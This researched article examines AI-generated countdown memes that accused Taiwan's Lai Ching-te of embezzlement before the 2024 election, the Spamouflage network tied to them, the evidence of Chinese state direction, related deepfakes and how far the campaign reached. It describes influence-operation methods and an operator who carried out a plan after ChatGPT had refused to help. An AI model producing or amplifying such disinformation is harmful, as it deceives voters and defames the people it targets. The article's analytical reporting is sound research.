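# Chinese state-linked AI memes accusing Lai Ching-te of embezzlement in Taiwan's 2024 election

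## Taiwan's 2024 election and the Spamouflage network

In December 2023, a month before Taiwan's presidential election, a covert network of social media accounts promoted a series of AI-generated memes accusing the front-runner, Lai Ching-te (William Lai), of embezzling public infrastructure money. Microsoft's Threat Analysis Center (MTAC) linked the network to the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) in *Same targets, new playbooks*, a threat report published on 4 April 2024. The report described the vote as the first foreign election in which Microsoft had seen a state actor use AI content.

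Researchers call this kind of activity an influence operation, an organised and usually covert effort to shape what a public believes or how it acts. Microsoft's report has only one sentence and one captioned illustration on the memes. Most of the published evidence concerns either the wider campaign against Lai's party or the network behind it, which researchers call Spamouflage. Those findings may not apply to the memes.

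### The vote of 13 January 2024

Taiwan voted on 13 January 2024 for a president and for all 113 members of its parliament, the Legislative Yuan. Lai, the sitting vice-president, stood for the ruling Democratic Progressive Party (DPP). Hou Yu-ih stood for the Kuomintang (KMT), the main opposition party, and Ko Wen-je for the smaller Taiwan People's Party (TPP). Tsai Ing-wen, the DPP president since 2016, had reached her term limit.

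Beijing claims Taiwan as part of China. Tsai regarded it as a sovereign state, according to an AFP report carried by Space War, and Beijing had halted high-level communication with her government. Hong Kong Free Press (2023) wrote that Beijing "detests" the DPP. Lai was Tsai's deputy, so his victory would keep the DPP in power and leave China policy much the same. BusinessLIVE (2023) reported that both opposition parties campaigned for better ties with China.

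Chinese officials presented the election as a choice between peace and war, with the DPP as the party of war. Taiwanese politicians used the same phrase, according to Brookings' *What lessons can Taiwan share with the world on election interference?*. This overlap makes posts attacking Lai harder to trace, because they could as easily come from a Taiwanese voter who disliked him as from an account run in China.

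Taiwan elects its president in a single round, and the candidate with the most votes wins, so a divided opposition helped Lai. Yuanyue Dang reported that polls suggested a joint KMT-TPP ticket was the opposition's best chance. *KMT and TPP struggle to finalize presidential ticket* (Wang, 2023) reports that the two parties failed to agree on one on 18 November. They tried again on 23 November in a live televised meeting, which broke down into arguments. Terry Gou, the founder of the electronics maker Foxconn, who was running as an independent, had arranged it. Lim (2023), in *Taiwan opposition's hopes for a unity ticket fall apart*, described the plan as dead within hours of the registration deadline. On 24 November the KMT and TPP registered separate candidates and Gou withdrew.

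*As Taiwan voted, Beijing spammed AI avatars, faked paternity tests* (2024), from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank, reports that Spamouflage posted far more attacks on the DPP after the joint ticket collapsed. It dates the collapse to 16 November, a week before the televised breakdown. If the increase began on the 16th, the parties were still bargaining, so the final split cannot have caused it. If ASPI only got the date of the collapse wrong, the increase may still have followed the split. ASPI gave no daily counts that would settle this, so I read the claim as a rough indication that the network became busier in late November, shortly before the memes appeared.

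Lai won with 5.59 million votes, or 40.05%, against 33.49% for Hou and 26.46% for Ko. *AI Disinformation Attacks and Taiwan's Responses during the 2024 Presidential Election*, by Hung, Fu and colleagues, notes that the DPP was the first party to win three presidential terms in a row. In parliament, the DPP fell from 61 seats to 51, six short of a majority, while the KMT took 52, the TPP eight and independents two. According to Brookings, Beijing interpreted the results as showing that the DPP had lost its mandate from mainstream opinion.

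### The network and its names

Graphika, a company that maps online communities, first identified the Spamouflage network in September 2019. Nimmo, Eib and Tamora (2019), in *Cross-Platform Spam Network Targeted Hong Kong Protests*, started from more than 3.5 million tweets that Twitter had published after removing accounts it tied to the Chinese state. Several of those accounts repeatedly linked to Rumor Shredder, a YouTube channel that attacked Guo Wengui, an émigré billionaire and critic of the Chinese Communist Party. The researchers searched for the channel's headlines, found other channels posting the same videos, and followed the links back to Twitter and on to Facebook. Parts of the network had been active since the second half of 2018.

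Many of the network's accounts were crudely inauthentic, meaning that they hid who ran them or pretended to be someone else, and they often looked hijacked or bought second-hand. One YouTube channel had collected almost all of its 796,000 views from episodes of *The Good Life*, a 1970s British sitcom. It then posted nothing for more than two years before returning in June 2019 with videos about Hong Kong politics. Between political posts, the accounts shared cats, landscapes and TikTok clips, apparently as cover. Graphika combined "spam" and "camouflage" to name the network Spamouflage Dragon, later shortened to Spamouflage.

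The network's subjects changed with the news. It attacked Guo and the Hong Kong protesters, then turned in early 2020 to praising China's handling of the pandemic, and that summer to English-language videos against the United States. In August 2023 it spread the story that an American "weather weapon" had started the wildfires in Hawaii. Butler (2024), of Google's Threat Analysis Group, reports in *Google disrupted over 10,000 instances of DRAGONBRIDGE activity in Q1 2024* that most of what the network produces has no political message. Butler also distinguishes hurried responses to breaking news from material that the operators prepare ahead of a known date and release in bulk. Google saw the second pattern before the Taiwan election.

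Google's name for the network is Dragonbridge, and Microsoft's is Storm-1376. Both companies say that they mean the network others call Spamouflage, though each sees a different part of it, and their figures for its size measure different things:

| Company | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Over 175 websites and 58 languages | The spread of the network's operations |
| Meta | More than 50 apps | Platforms the network had targeted by August 2023 |
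| Butler, for Google | Over 65,000 instances in 2023 | Activity that Google disrupted on YouTube and Blogger |

Meta's *Raising Online Defenses Through Transparency and Collaboration* (2023) described Spamouflage as the largest known cross-platform covert influence operation in the world. Meta had for the first time identified scattered clusters of activity as one operation, and it linked them to individuals associated with Chinese law enforcement. It removed 7,704 Facebook accounts and 954 pages, according to The Hill's *Meta says it disrupted 'largest known cross-platform' China-linked disinformation campaign*. These numbers cover the whole network, whose posts real users mostly ignored, and do not show how many accounts promoted the memes about Lai.

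### Its use of AI before the election

Spamouflage had used AI for at least three years by the time the memes appeared. *Spamouflage Goes to America*, by Nimmo, François and colleagues, reported that in the summer of 2020 clusters of its accounts had AI-generated faces as profile pictures. The faces came from generative adversarial networks (GANs), an earlier kind of image generator. GANs tended to put the eyes in the same place in every portrait, and the eyes lined up when the researchers overlaid the pictures.

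The network next used AI-generated presenters. In February 2023, Graphika's *Deepfake It Till You Make It* described two videos, seen in late 2022, in which a man and a woman read the news for an outlet called Wolf News. The analysts first thought they were paid actors, but a reverse image search led them to unrelated marketing videos featuring the same two people. In one, the man introduces himself as an avatar. Both were stock characters from Synthesia, a British company whose subscriptions started at $30 a month. Graphika had not previously seen a state-aligned operation use video of AI-generated people.

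In Microsoft's *Sophistication, scope, and scale* (September 2023), MTAC reported that accounts it suspected of belonging to Chinese influence operations had been posting AI-generated still images since about March. One showed the Statue of Liberty with too many fingers on the hand holding the torch. Microsoft did not attribute those images to Spamouflage by name, so they are weaker evidence about this network than the Wolf News videos are. Microsoft's April 2024 report is more direct, stating that Storm-1376 used AI-generated images of burning roads and houses in its posts about the Hawaii fires. In *China, North Korea pursue new targets while honing cyber capabilities*, a post accompanying the September 2023 report, Microsoft said it expected Taiwan and the United States to remain top priorities for China, with elections due in 2024.

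### Who disclosed what, and when

ASPI published its analysis on 18 January 2024, five days after the vote. Its analysts described Spamouflage accounts that attacked DPP candidates and promoted *The Secret History of Tsai Ing-wen*, a 318-page collection of false claims about the outgoing president. They also described a separate China-based group that spread a fake paternity test about Lai. Doublethink Lab, a Taipei organisation that studies Chinese influence, presented initial findings the next day. Its analyst Jerry Yu told Taiwan News that December had been a turning point in the campaign.

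Microsoft reported the memes on 4 April. Google's account of 26 June focused on the *Secret History* videos, which Butler called the largest Dragonbridge campaign using generative AI that Google had observed. Doublethink Lab published another report on 13 August. Later work has covered only the larger episodes. The two case studies in Ferenczy and Lau (2025), in *From Taipei to Brussels*, cover the *Secret History* and rumours about Indian migrant workers. Neither ASPI nor Google mentioned the countdown memes, so Microsoft is the original source for them.

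### How far Microsoft's "first" extends

Microsoft wrote that its threat intelligence team had never before "witnessed a nation state actor using AI content" to try to sway a vote in another country. Microsoft's *China tests US voter fault lines and ramps AI content* repeated the sentence the same day. The claim covers only what Microsoft had seen and does not rule out earlier cases. It refers to all the AI material about Taiwanese politicians from CCP-linked actors, including fake audio and synthetic news anchors, not only the memes.

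It is consistent with Microsoft's earlier reporting. The company had described Chinese accounts posing as American voters before the November 2022 midterm elections, but it dated the AI-generated pictures to March 2023.

The closest earlier case is a small network that Facebook removed in September 2020. Facebook tied it to people involved in past activity by the Internet Research Agency, the Russian organisation known for interfering in the 2016 US election. The network promoted a fake news site called PeaceData. In *IRA Again*, Nimmo, François and colleagues concluded with high confidence that all six of the staff portraits they examined were AI-generated. Only about 5% of the site's English articles dealt mainly with the US election, but the researchers saw these as an attempt to steer left-wing readers away from Joe Biden's campaign.

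Whether PeaceData disproves the "first" claim depends on what counts as AI content. Microsoft's definition, "AI-enhanced and AI-generated media", covers PeaceData's synthetic portraits. But the portraits only disguised who was spreading the message, while in Taiwan the AI output carried the message itself. PeaceData's articles were either copied from other sites or written by freelancers, most of whom seem not to have known whom they were writing for. Spamouflage's activity in 2020 is a weaker precedent. The network used AI-generated faces and posted a video about the contest between Trump and Biden, but Graphika's examples of the faces come from comments on a different video.

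In two other cases from 2023, by contrast, the AI content addressed an election directly, but no one has established that a state produced it. In Slovakia, a fake recording of the opposition politician Michal Šimečka discussing electoral fraud spread two days before the September vote. De Nadal and Jančárik (2024), in *Beyond the deepfake hype*, trace its spread through Slovak politicians and Telegram channels but do not say who made it. The press freedom group IPI warned that the motive might never be known unless the authorities identified the source.

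In the other case, from Taiwan itself, news outlets received a 58-second recording on 16 August 2023 in which Ko Wen-je appeared to accuse Lai of embezzlement, about four months before the memes made a similar charge. Hung and colleagues report that Taiwan's investigation bureau judged it very likely to be a deepfake, and Taiwan FactCheck Center's *Seeing is not believing* lists it among the earliest deepfakes aimed at this election. If investigators traced either recording to a government, the first known case would be earlier than the memes. On present evidence, Microsoft's statement is accurate as a description of what Microsoft had seen, though PeaceData is a partial precedent.

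## What the memes said and how they were used

### The countdown series

The December memes belonged to a series of pictures that counted down the days to the DPP's removal from power. Microsoft reproduced two of them and said in the caption that they accused Lai of embezzling funds from the Forward-looking Infrastructure Development Program, a large public works scheme. According to the illustration's text description, the same figure appears in both pictures, with a red X in one of them. Other pictures in the series may not have made the embezzlement charge, and some may have shown little more than the number of days left.

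Microsoft gives the slogan as "X days", where X is a number that changed, but does not say which day the count ended on. It was probably election day, since the new president would not take office until May. If so, the number would have fallen from 43 on 1 December to 13 on New Year's Eve.

The format gives a network of fake accounts a reason to post every day, even when there is no news, and an image generator can produce a new picture for each day at almost no cost. The format also fits Butler's pattern of material prepared ahead of a known date, although Butler was not writing about these memes.

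Microsoft did not name the image generator, say how many memes there were, or identify the accounts and platforms that carried them. It stated as fact that AI had made the pictures but did not explain how it knew, while it called a voice recording from election day only "suspected" AI. In a blog post published the same day as its report, Microsoft also mentioned memes of other Taiwanese officials and of Chinese dissidents around the world, but did not say whether any of those had a countdown.

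The memes used simplified characters, the script of mainland China, while Taiwan uses traditional characters. The difference is easy to see in the DPP's name, which is 民進黨 in Taiwan and 民进党 on the mainland. Many Taiwanese readers could work out a short caption in simplified characters, but they would probably guess that its author came from the mainland, which would make the meme less convincing as the words of a fed-up local voter. The operators may have been careless, or they may have been writing partly for Chinese speakers outside Taiwan. Microsoft noted the script but did not say which explanation it favoured.

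Fact-checkers in Taiwan also look for signs of mainland origin. In the Taiwan FactCheck Center article *賴清德軟禁蔡英文、兩人大打出手*, Ma (馬) traced a 2022 rumour that Lai and Tsai had come to blows at Tsai's birthday party. It circulated mainly in Taiwanese political groups, but YouTube accounts using simplified characters and presenters with mainland accents also passed it on. Ma writes that the story was too absurd to convince most Taiwanese, but it became material for joke pictures there. People in Taiwan can therefore still use a foreign-looking meme, though perhaps as a joke. Nobody has published evidence that this happened to the countdown memes.

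### The infrastructure programme and the charge against Lai

The accusation refers to a real programme, which was contentious from the start. Premier Lin Chuan announced it in March 2017, during Tsai's first term. The government planned to borrow NT$882.49 billion (about US$29 billion) over eight years through a special budget. Railways would get NT$424.1 billion and water projects NT$250.7 billion, with the rest going to urban and rural projects, digital infrastructure and renewable energy. A commentary in the Taipei Times (2017) praised the programme's intentions but found its goals unclear. By May, civic groups were protesting against the bill (Chiu, 2017, *Civic Groups Protest Against President Tsai’s Special Act*).

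In July, KMT legislators occupied the speaker's podium in parliament until the DPP agreed to a smaller first stage of NT$420 billion over four years and a second stage capped at the same amount. *Forward-looking budget cut in half* (Lin, 2017) reports that the KMT attacked the railway spending by citing low metro use in the southern city of Kaohsiung. Rosalia Wu of the DPP replied that Taipei residents could take a metro for granted while southerners still saw it as a luxury. The act passed on 5 July with an article calling for the punishment of officials whose illegal conduct held up a project. Invest Taiwan's *2024 BRAVO! TAIWAN* (2024), a government publication, puts the final special budget at NT$770 billion in four phases from 2017 to 2024, so the programme was still running when the memes appeared.

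Suspicion of the infrastructure programme also predates the memes by six years. *Taiwan infrastructure plan risks corruption and waste* (2017) describes fears of corruption and accusations of partisan patronage, which gave the opposition many openings to attack Tsai's government. These were worries about how politicians might spend the money, not evidence that Lai stole any of it. They help explain the choice of subject, since a Taiwanese reader might well have already heard complaints about the programme.

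Lai also had a real connection to the programme. According to Radio Taiwan International's *Taiwan News Encyclopedia* (2017), the legislature passed the NT$107.1 billion budget for the first phase on 31 August 2017. About a week later Lai, until then mayor of Tainan, replaced Lin Chuan as premier, and he held the post until January 2019. The first phase ran from September 2017 to December 2018, so almost all of it fell under his cabinet. But responsibility for the money was spread across the National Development Council, which oversaw the programme, and the agencies and local governments that drew up budgets for their own projects.

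Microsoft's report does not assess whether the charge was true. The Taipei Times' *China practiced in Taiwan to disrupt elections* (2024), a story credited to The Guardian, called the claims baseless, but the Taipei Times text gives no reason. Neither source cites an investigation of the charge, and Microsoft's description of the memes mentions no project, sum or date that anyone could check against the programme's accounts. The accusation is therefore unsupported, a weaker verdict than fact-checkers reached on some other fakes in this election.

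### Overlap with the opposition's campaign

The demand behind the countdown was not unusual in Taiwan. The Taipei Times (2024) reported that Hou asked for votes at a January rally "so that there is a change in the ruling party". Focus Taiwan's *KMT calls on Ko supporters to vote strategically and prevent DPP presidency* (2024) reported that on 6 January he urged TPP supporters to back him and stop the DPP from staying in power.

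Complaints about corruption were just as common. In early December, the Taipei Times (2023) quoted anonymous KMT members who described corruption as inherent in the DPP government. They cited a lending scam and a shooting in Tainan allegedly linked to the local solar industry. They also accused the DPP of profiting from shortages of eggs, Covid tests and vaccines.

The memes repeated two themes that Lai's domestic opponents were already using, but this doesn't show that the operators copied a particular Taiwanese slogan. Hou's appeals date from January, after the countdown had begun, and Microsoft's caption gives the memes' wording only in English, so showing that would require comparing the Chinese texts. The overlap in themes still matters because a genuine KMT supporter might have posted almost everything in a countdown meme except its script.

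### The separate charge about military spending

ASPI found a different embezzlement accusation in posts by accounts it linked to Spamouflage. The accounts, on X, Facebook, Medium and Taiwanese blog sites, claimed that Lai had embezzled military procurement money. They called Lai and his running mate, Hsiao Bi-khim, "America's pets".

Their most common story was that the two had secretly signed a NT$2 trillion (US$65 billion) arms purchase with the United States to help the DPP win. That is more than twice the special budget for the whole infrastructure programme. ASPI noted that no authoritative source had reported such a deal and judged the claim almost certainly disinformation. The story fit Beijing's portrayal of the DPP as the party of war, unlike an accusation about railways and waterworks.

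Microsoft and ASPI report different embezzlement charges against Lai from the same election. The charge Microsoft reports involves the infrastructure programme, while the one ASPI reports involves arms purchases, and neither source mentions the other charge. ASPI also does not describe the procurement posts as AI-generated. Its list of platforms therefore does not show where the memes Microsoft describes appeared.

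### The other AI fakes on Microsoft's timeline

Microsoft included the memes in a timeline of AI content from December 2023 to January 2024. E, a volunteer on the Taiwanese fact-checking site Cofacts, listed what Microsoft's report covered: the infrastructure embezzlement charge, a video about Lai's supposed mistresses, the "Spring Breeze" video, the *Secret History* of Tsai and a recording of Terry Gou. Rappler's *Chinese cyber threats target PH, ASEAN nations amid Western military exercises* adds that Spamouflage amplified the memes and the video about Lai's private life.

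In that video a female presenter claimed that Lai had mistresses and fathered children with them. Li (2024), in *Seeing is not believing (part II)*, traced the content to unsubstantiated rumours from about a decade earlier. The presenter's lip movements and facial features and the blurred objects in the background showed that the video was AI-generated. According to ASPI, a separate group made a similar allegation in January with the forged paternity test.

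The accounts that spread the video also looked fake. Chen (陳) reports in *選舉傳言新招! 用AI生成的政治影音 再用假帳號擴散* that the Taiwan FactCheck Center examined 101 Facebook accounts that had posted, shared or commented on it. Ninety-eight of them first showed public activity between 16 September and 1 December 2022. Ninety-four publicly showed only a profile picture, and five had filled their pages with photos and text copied from Instagram. To test how much work such a video takes, the Center's reporter fed part of an article into an AI tool and had a watchable video in two minutes. A version with a presenter, narration and subtitles took less than half an hour.

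Microsoft reported that AI presenters made with CapCut, an editing tool from TikTok's owner ByteDance, appeared in several campaigns featuring Taiwanese officials. It did not say which tool was used to make the mistress video. According to the Investigation Bureau, as reported by Li, uploaders put the AI videos from those weeks on YouTube, Facebook and other platforms, and Facebook pages, some run from Cambodia and Myanmar, then boosted them. The bureau said the videos went on to reach Taiwanese groups that normally discussed entertainment, religion or community affairs.

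The "Spring Breeze" video claimed that Lai had once been an informant for the Investigation Bureau. According to Cofacts, a YouTube account called TrueTJL posted it on 22 December. Three days later the Bureau announced that the video was AI-generated or a deepfake and that it had traced an IP address to mainland China. MrOrz, another Cofacts volunteer, reports that Lin Chao-lun, a retired investigator, denied that the voice attributed to him in the recording was his and filed a complaint. Chen found that eight YouTube channels uploaded the video on the day of the Bureau's announcement. Three were newly created, and two others had previously carried videos unrelated to Taiwanese politics and seemed to have belonged to foreigners.

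AI fakes with no published link to Spamouflage circulated at the same time. In one recording, a fake Lai called himself "immoral Lai" and said that the DPP was full of scandals. Experts who analysed it for the Taiwan FactCheck Center found that the voice was synthetic. In another fake, someone dubbed a 2022 television interview about Ukraine with the US congressman Rob Wittman so that he seemed to endorse Lai. Microsoft's text mentions neither fake, and their appearance in the same weeks is no reason to attribute them to the network.

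The attempt to exploit Terry Gou began at the turn of the year, when an open letter circulated in his name endorsing another candidate. The fact-checking site MyGoPen debunked it on 1 January and the Taiwan FactCheck Center on 11 January. Gou's campaign said the letter was not genuine and announced legal action. On 13 January, election day, Spamouflage posted videos on YouTube in which Gou's voice appeared to endorse the same candidate. YouTube acted against them before many users had seen them. Gou had not formally endorsed anyone, and Microsoft judged the voice likely to be AI-generated because he had made no such statement.

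CyberScoop's *Chinese hackers turn to AI to meddle in elections* reports that Microsoft attributed both the letter and the audio to Spamouflage, but Microsoft's report attributes only the audio. It says the letter had been circulating days earlier and does not describe it as AI-generated. Microsoft does not name the candidate endorsed in the audio, but E identifies him as Hou Yu-ih. If that is right, the recording served the same purpose as the countdown, since an endorsement from Gou might have drawn some of his former supporters to the DPP's main rival.

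## The evidence linking the campaign to the Chinese state

Blaming the Chinese state for the memes involves three claims: that the accounts promoting them belonged to Spamouflage, that the state runs Spamouflage, and that the state ordered this campaign. The public evidence that Chinese police are involved in Spamouflage is fairly strong. But only Microsoft has tied the memes to Spamouflage, and nobody has published an order for the campaign.

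### Linking the accounts to Spamouflage

ASPI judged it "very likely" that the accounts it studied were linked to Spamouflage, for two main reasons. First, accounts attacking Lai and his running mate had taken part in earlier Spamouflage campaigns against Guo Wengui, other Chinese dissidents and the Chinese virologist Yan Limeng, and had spread disinformation about Japan's release of treated wastewater from Fukushima. Second, the accounts tended to post between 9am and 9pm Beijing time.

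The reuse of accounts is the better evidence. Many people in Taiwan disliked Lai, but few would have had reason to attack Guo, Yan and Japanese wastewater policy from the same account. Accounts do change hands, and Spamouflage often bought them second-hand. But the older posts on these accounts were already Spamouflage material, so if someone else posted the attacks on Lai, the network would have had to pass the accounts to another operator who also wanted to attack the DPP.

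The posting hours are much weaker evidence, because Taiwan and mainland China share a time zone, and a voter in Taipei would also post mostly between 9am and 9pm. Nimmo, Torrey and colleagues (2023) found a more distinctive pattern in *Adversarial Threat Report*, Meta's account of its August 2023 takedown. Clusters of Spamouflage accounts were busy in mid-morning and early afternoon, paused at lunch and supper, and were active again in a final burst in the evening, like staff working shifts in an office. ASPI did not say whether the accounts attacking Lai followed the same pattern.

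ASPI found two further clues to the origin of the *Secret History* of Tsai. The file first appeared on Zenodo, an open research repository where Spamouflage had earlier posted a paper blaming the United States for Covid-19. Its remaining metadata showed that its author had used a Chinese word processor rarely found outside the mainland.

None of this evidence covers the memes, which ASPI did not mention. Microsoft published no account data for them, and the endnotes to its report give no source. The notes do link to archived posts for other Spamouflage campaigns in the report, including one about a train derailment in Kentucky. Microsoft had "moderate" confidence that the CCP ran a set of accounts posing as American voters, but it gave no confidence level for the memes. The company had tracked the network for some time and probably had data that outsiders lack, so its attribution of the memes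 deserves weight, although nobody outside Microsoft can check it.

### The second network and the fake DNA test

A shared theme is weak evidence that posts come from the same source. The fake DNA test about Lai's supposed child resembled the AI-generated video about mistresses in theme, but ASPI traced the test to a different China-based network.

An anonymous user uploaded the test to BreachForums, a hacking forum, on 7 January 2024. ASPI agreed with Radio Free Asia's fact-checkers that the test was likely fake, because the figures were misaligned and the box for interpreting the result lacked the usual conclusion. The first person to share the forum post did so on 4chan, from an IP address in Thailand. Inauthentic accounts then mentioned "Lai Ching-te's illegitimate son" nearly 20,000 times on X, Facebook, YouTube and other sites, over 13,000 of them on 12 January, the eve of the election.

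The same accounts had earlier shared links to supposedly leaked Taiwanese government documents, which had appeared on BreachForums on 17 December. Almost all of those on X had retweeted @NickJonas154141, an account that Meta had already identified as part of a China-based network. They posed as Indian citizens and criticised India's government, mainly for readers in the north-eastern state of Manipur. One used a photograph apparently stolen from an engineer in Nepal, and its only post in Chinese was about Lai's DNA test. ASPI judged it "likely" that the accounts were connected to the network Meta had exposed, but was more confident about the link to Spamouflage.

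Meta's *Q3 2023 Adversarial Threat Report* (2023) says the company investigates such operations by their behaviour rather than their content. This distinction matters for the DNA test, because an analyst going by subject alone might have attributed nearly 20,000 mentions of it to Spamouflage when they came from someone else's accounts.

Evidence that an account is Chinese does not show that it belongs to Spamouflage, because there were several Chinese operations. Meta took down five networks from China in 2023, more than from any other country, according to Rappler. More have appeared since, including one that Meta disclosed in March 2026. *China's Disinformation Operations in Taiwan Are Changing with AI* (Jao, 2026) describes how its operators used Taiwanese proxy addresses to look local and spent $15,000 on advertising. In November 2026, Taiwan flagged nearly 2,700 more accounts to Meta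 as apparently part of a Chinese campaign, according to Reuters' *Taiwan tells Meta thousands of China-linked accounts seek to influence elections* (2026).

### Who runs Spamouflage

In April 2023 US prosecutors charged 34 officers of China's Ministry of Public Security, the national police, with harassing critics of the Chinese government online. According to the Justice Department's announcement, *34 Officers of People's Republic of China National Police Charged*, they belonged to the 912 Special Project Working Group, a task force based at a ministry site in Beijing. The group allegedly created thousands of fake personas. Ministry headquarters chose the topics, and new members received a guide on how to set up accounts and avoid appearing to flood a platform. The group tracked its officers' performance and rewarded those who ran several personas undetected.

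Lawfare lists the two charges as conspiracy to transmit interstate threats and conspiracy to commit interstate harassment. All 34 officers were at large when prosecutors announced the case, so no court had tested the allegations. The announcement does not name Spamouflage or mention Taiwan. ASPI connects the case to Spamouflage, citing internal communications that the Justice Department disclosed. It adds that the network coordinates with the Foreign Ministry and the United Front Work Department, a Communist Party body that cultivates support outside the party.

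Four months later, Meta linked Spamouflage by name to Chinese law enforcement. It did not publish its evidence for that link or name a police unit, but it did publish signs of central organisation. Groups of accounts run from places hundreds of miles apart shared proxy servers. Hundreds of accounts posted identical comments written as if from personal experience, and some of the comments included what looked like a serial number, as though someone had copied the text from a numbered list. Taiwan was among the network's targets, and one video urged Tsai and her military leaders to surrender.

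The most detailed later evidence comes from OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026). OpenAI banned a ChatGPT user whom it linked to Chinese law enforcement and who had been using the chatbot to polish status reports on "cyber special operations", meaning covert campaigns against critics and foreign governments. According to one report, 300 operators worked on these campaigns in the user's province. Other reports mentioned similar teams elsewhere.

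Some of these claims matched material already online. The user described a website called the "pro-Japan exhibition hall", which published personal information about more than 20 dissidents. That exact phrase was the logo of a site OpenAI had linked to Spamouflage in May 2024. The user also described faking an obituary and gravestone photographs for the dissident Jie Lijian, and false reports of Jie's death had spread in August 2023. The user could have read about the website in OpenAI's earlier disclosure, but would have had little reason to claim it in an internal report.

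OpenAI said it could not prove or disprove everything the user wrote, and officials reporting on their own work may exaggerate it. The published examples do not include the 2024 election, but they help reconcile the earlier findings. US prosecutors described a task force in Beijing, while Meta saw teams scattered across China using shared material. A police system with central direction and provincial teams would fit both, although nobody has shown that all three sources describe the same organisation.

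The police do not directly run every Chinese operation. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes two groups of accounts that it did not attribute to Spamouflage. A private technology company with provincial governments as clients probably ran one of them. The other used terms common in China's public security system, but OpenAI could not establish which institution its operators belonged to. Contractors might also do some of Spamouflage's work, so the evidence of police involvement does not show that a police officer posted the memes.

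Microsoft became more confident in its attribution of the network after its April 2024 report. "Storm-1376" was a provisional name. In The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast's *Gingham Typhoon's Cyber Expansion Into the South Pacific* (2024), released that October, the MTAC analyst Nick Monaco explained that the company had since moved the network into its "Flood" category, which it uses for influence actors associated with a government once it has enough attribution data. Monaco did not say what the new data were.

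Chinese officials have said little about these findings. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) included a denial that began "I'm not familiar with what you mentioned", but the denial concerned OpenAI's findings, not the memes. China's Taiwan Affairs Office has said, in relation to Taiwan's elections, that it respects the island's "social systems".

### Whether Beijing ordered the campaign

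The best evidence of high-level involvement is a meeting in Beijing shortly before the election. According to the Reuters story *Taiwan intel says China leadership meet on election interference*, Wang Huning, the party's fourth-ranked leader, convened it to coordinate work on the vote. Taiwanese security officials said senior staff from the party's Publicity Department, the State Security and Defence ministries and the Taiwan Affairs Office attended. According to a Taiwanese memo summarising the intelligence, the Publicity Department and Base 311, a psychological warfare unit of the Chinese military, were to run social media campaigns. The Taiwan Affairs Office and the United Front Work Department were to handle exchanges with Taiwanese politicians and cheap flights home for voters living in China.

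All of this rests on Taiwanese intelligence, which officials passed to journalists anonymously. Cheung, reporting for CNN, described how a senior security official briefed a selected group of reporters. The officials worked for a DPP government that stood to gain if voters worried about Chinese interference. That doesn't make the account false, but the several news stories about the meeting don't independently confirm it, and neither does ASPI's reference to it, which came in a recommendation that Taiwan share its memo with other democracies.

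Even if the account is accurate, it doesn't connect the meeting to the memes. The Ministry of Public Security, the agency implicated in the American case, is not among the reported participants. The list may be incomplete, or Spamouflage may take work from more than one agency. The Japan Times (2023) put the meeting in early December, but Microsoft dates the memes only to "December", so the countdown could have started before the meeting.

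The memes also fit poorly with what the meeting reportedly decided. According to the memo, China would keep presenting the vote as a choice between peace and war, but the memes accused Lai of stealing public money. Cheung reported that Wang told officials to be more discreet, yet a daily countdown in simplified characters was conspicuous, though the script is only weak evidence of who wrote it. The meeting is evidence that Beijing wanted to influence the election, but not that anyone at the meeting approved the memes.

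How the network works is a more general argument for state direction. If police headquarters sets topics and operators receive their material centrally, someone in authority probably wanted attacks on the DPP. That person could have given only a broad instruction and left a local team to think of the countdown.

OpenAI's February report describes an example of planning at that level. In mid-October 2025 the user asked ChatGPT to help design a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who had criticised human rights in Inner Mongolia. The plan had six parts, including complaints to politicians from fake foreign residents. ChatGPT refused, but by the end of the month the user was editing a report on a campaign that followed much of the plan. The user seems to have had some say in the design, though OpenAI's account does not show who chose the target. The memes could have come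 about similarly, with the state choosing the target and junior staff choosing the method.

### Who made the memes

Microsoft says that Spamouflage "promoted" the memes, which leaves open whether it made them. According to the caption to Microsoft's timeline of AI content in the election, in the PDF of its report, the network "amplified several" of the items and was responsible for creating content in "at least two campaigns". The web version omits "at least". Neither version identifies the two campaigns.

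Rappler says the network "amplified" the memes. If that word comes from Microsoft's own labelling of the timeline, Spamouflage probably did not create them. But Microsoft uses a vaguer word in its text, and says in its introduction that Chinese influence actors both spread other people's AI content and make their own, including memes. The daily numbering might suggest that whoever posted the pictures also planned them, but the network could just as easily have posted a set supplied by someone else.

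Someone other than Spamouflage could have made the memes, such as another CCP-linked actor, a contractor, or a private citizen with no link to the state. Microsoft reported that by the winter other CCP-linked actors were using more kinds of AI content, with a notable rise in material about Taiwanese politicians. Spamouflage also had a record of reusing content. During its campaign about the Fukushima wastewater, its accounts and influencers uploaded three identical videos, and some of its content had come from influencers tied to Chinese state media. Microsoft thought that such matching posts might indicate coordination or direction.

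Microsoft's claim that this was a first concerns a state actor "using" AI content, so it would hold even if someone outside the Chinese state had made the memes. However, the memes do not prove that the Chinese state generated AI pictures of Lai.

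## How many people the campaign reached and whether it moved votes

Microsoft published no view counts, share counts or audience figures for the memes, so their reach is unknown. Its report has a section headed "AI surges (but fails to sway)", but that judgment covers AI content from several Chinese actors, some of it about Canada and Myanmar. Microsoft later wrote that the effect of such content on audiences "remains low", but did not explain how it measured this.

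More definite evidence has to come from the rest of the network's output or from other rumours about Lai. Reach (how many real people saw something) and effect (whether it changed their beliefs or votes) need separate evidence, since a widely seen post may persuade nobody.

### The network's audience

The largest set of numbers covers all the Spamouflage activity Google caught on YouTube in 2023. Butler reports that Google disabled over 57,000 of the network's channels that year, and that 80% of them had no subscribers. Google also suspended more than 900,000 videos, of which over 65% had fewer than 100 views and 30% had none. Almost all the views and comments the videos did get came from the network's own accounts.

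Based on these percentages, up to 315,000 videos could have had 100 views or more, and Butler doesn't say how many views the most popular ones had. The totals also include the network's non-political spam, and the memes were still pictures, which may never have appeared on YouTube.

Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, studied the network on other platforms and usually found little or no organic engagement there either. One small group of accounts did better, mainly on X. Those accounts posed as US residents, copied posts from real users, shared AI-generated images and joined "follow trains", in which users agree to follow one another. So the network could sometimes find an audience when it disguised its accounts more carefully, which it doesn't appear to have done with the countdown in simplified characters.

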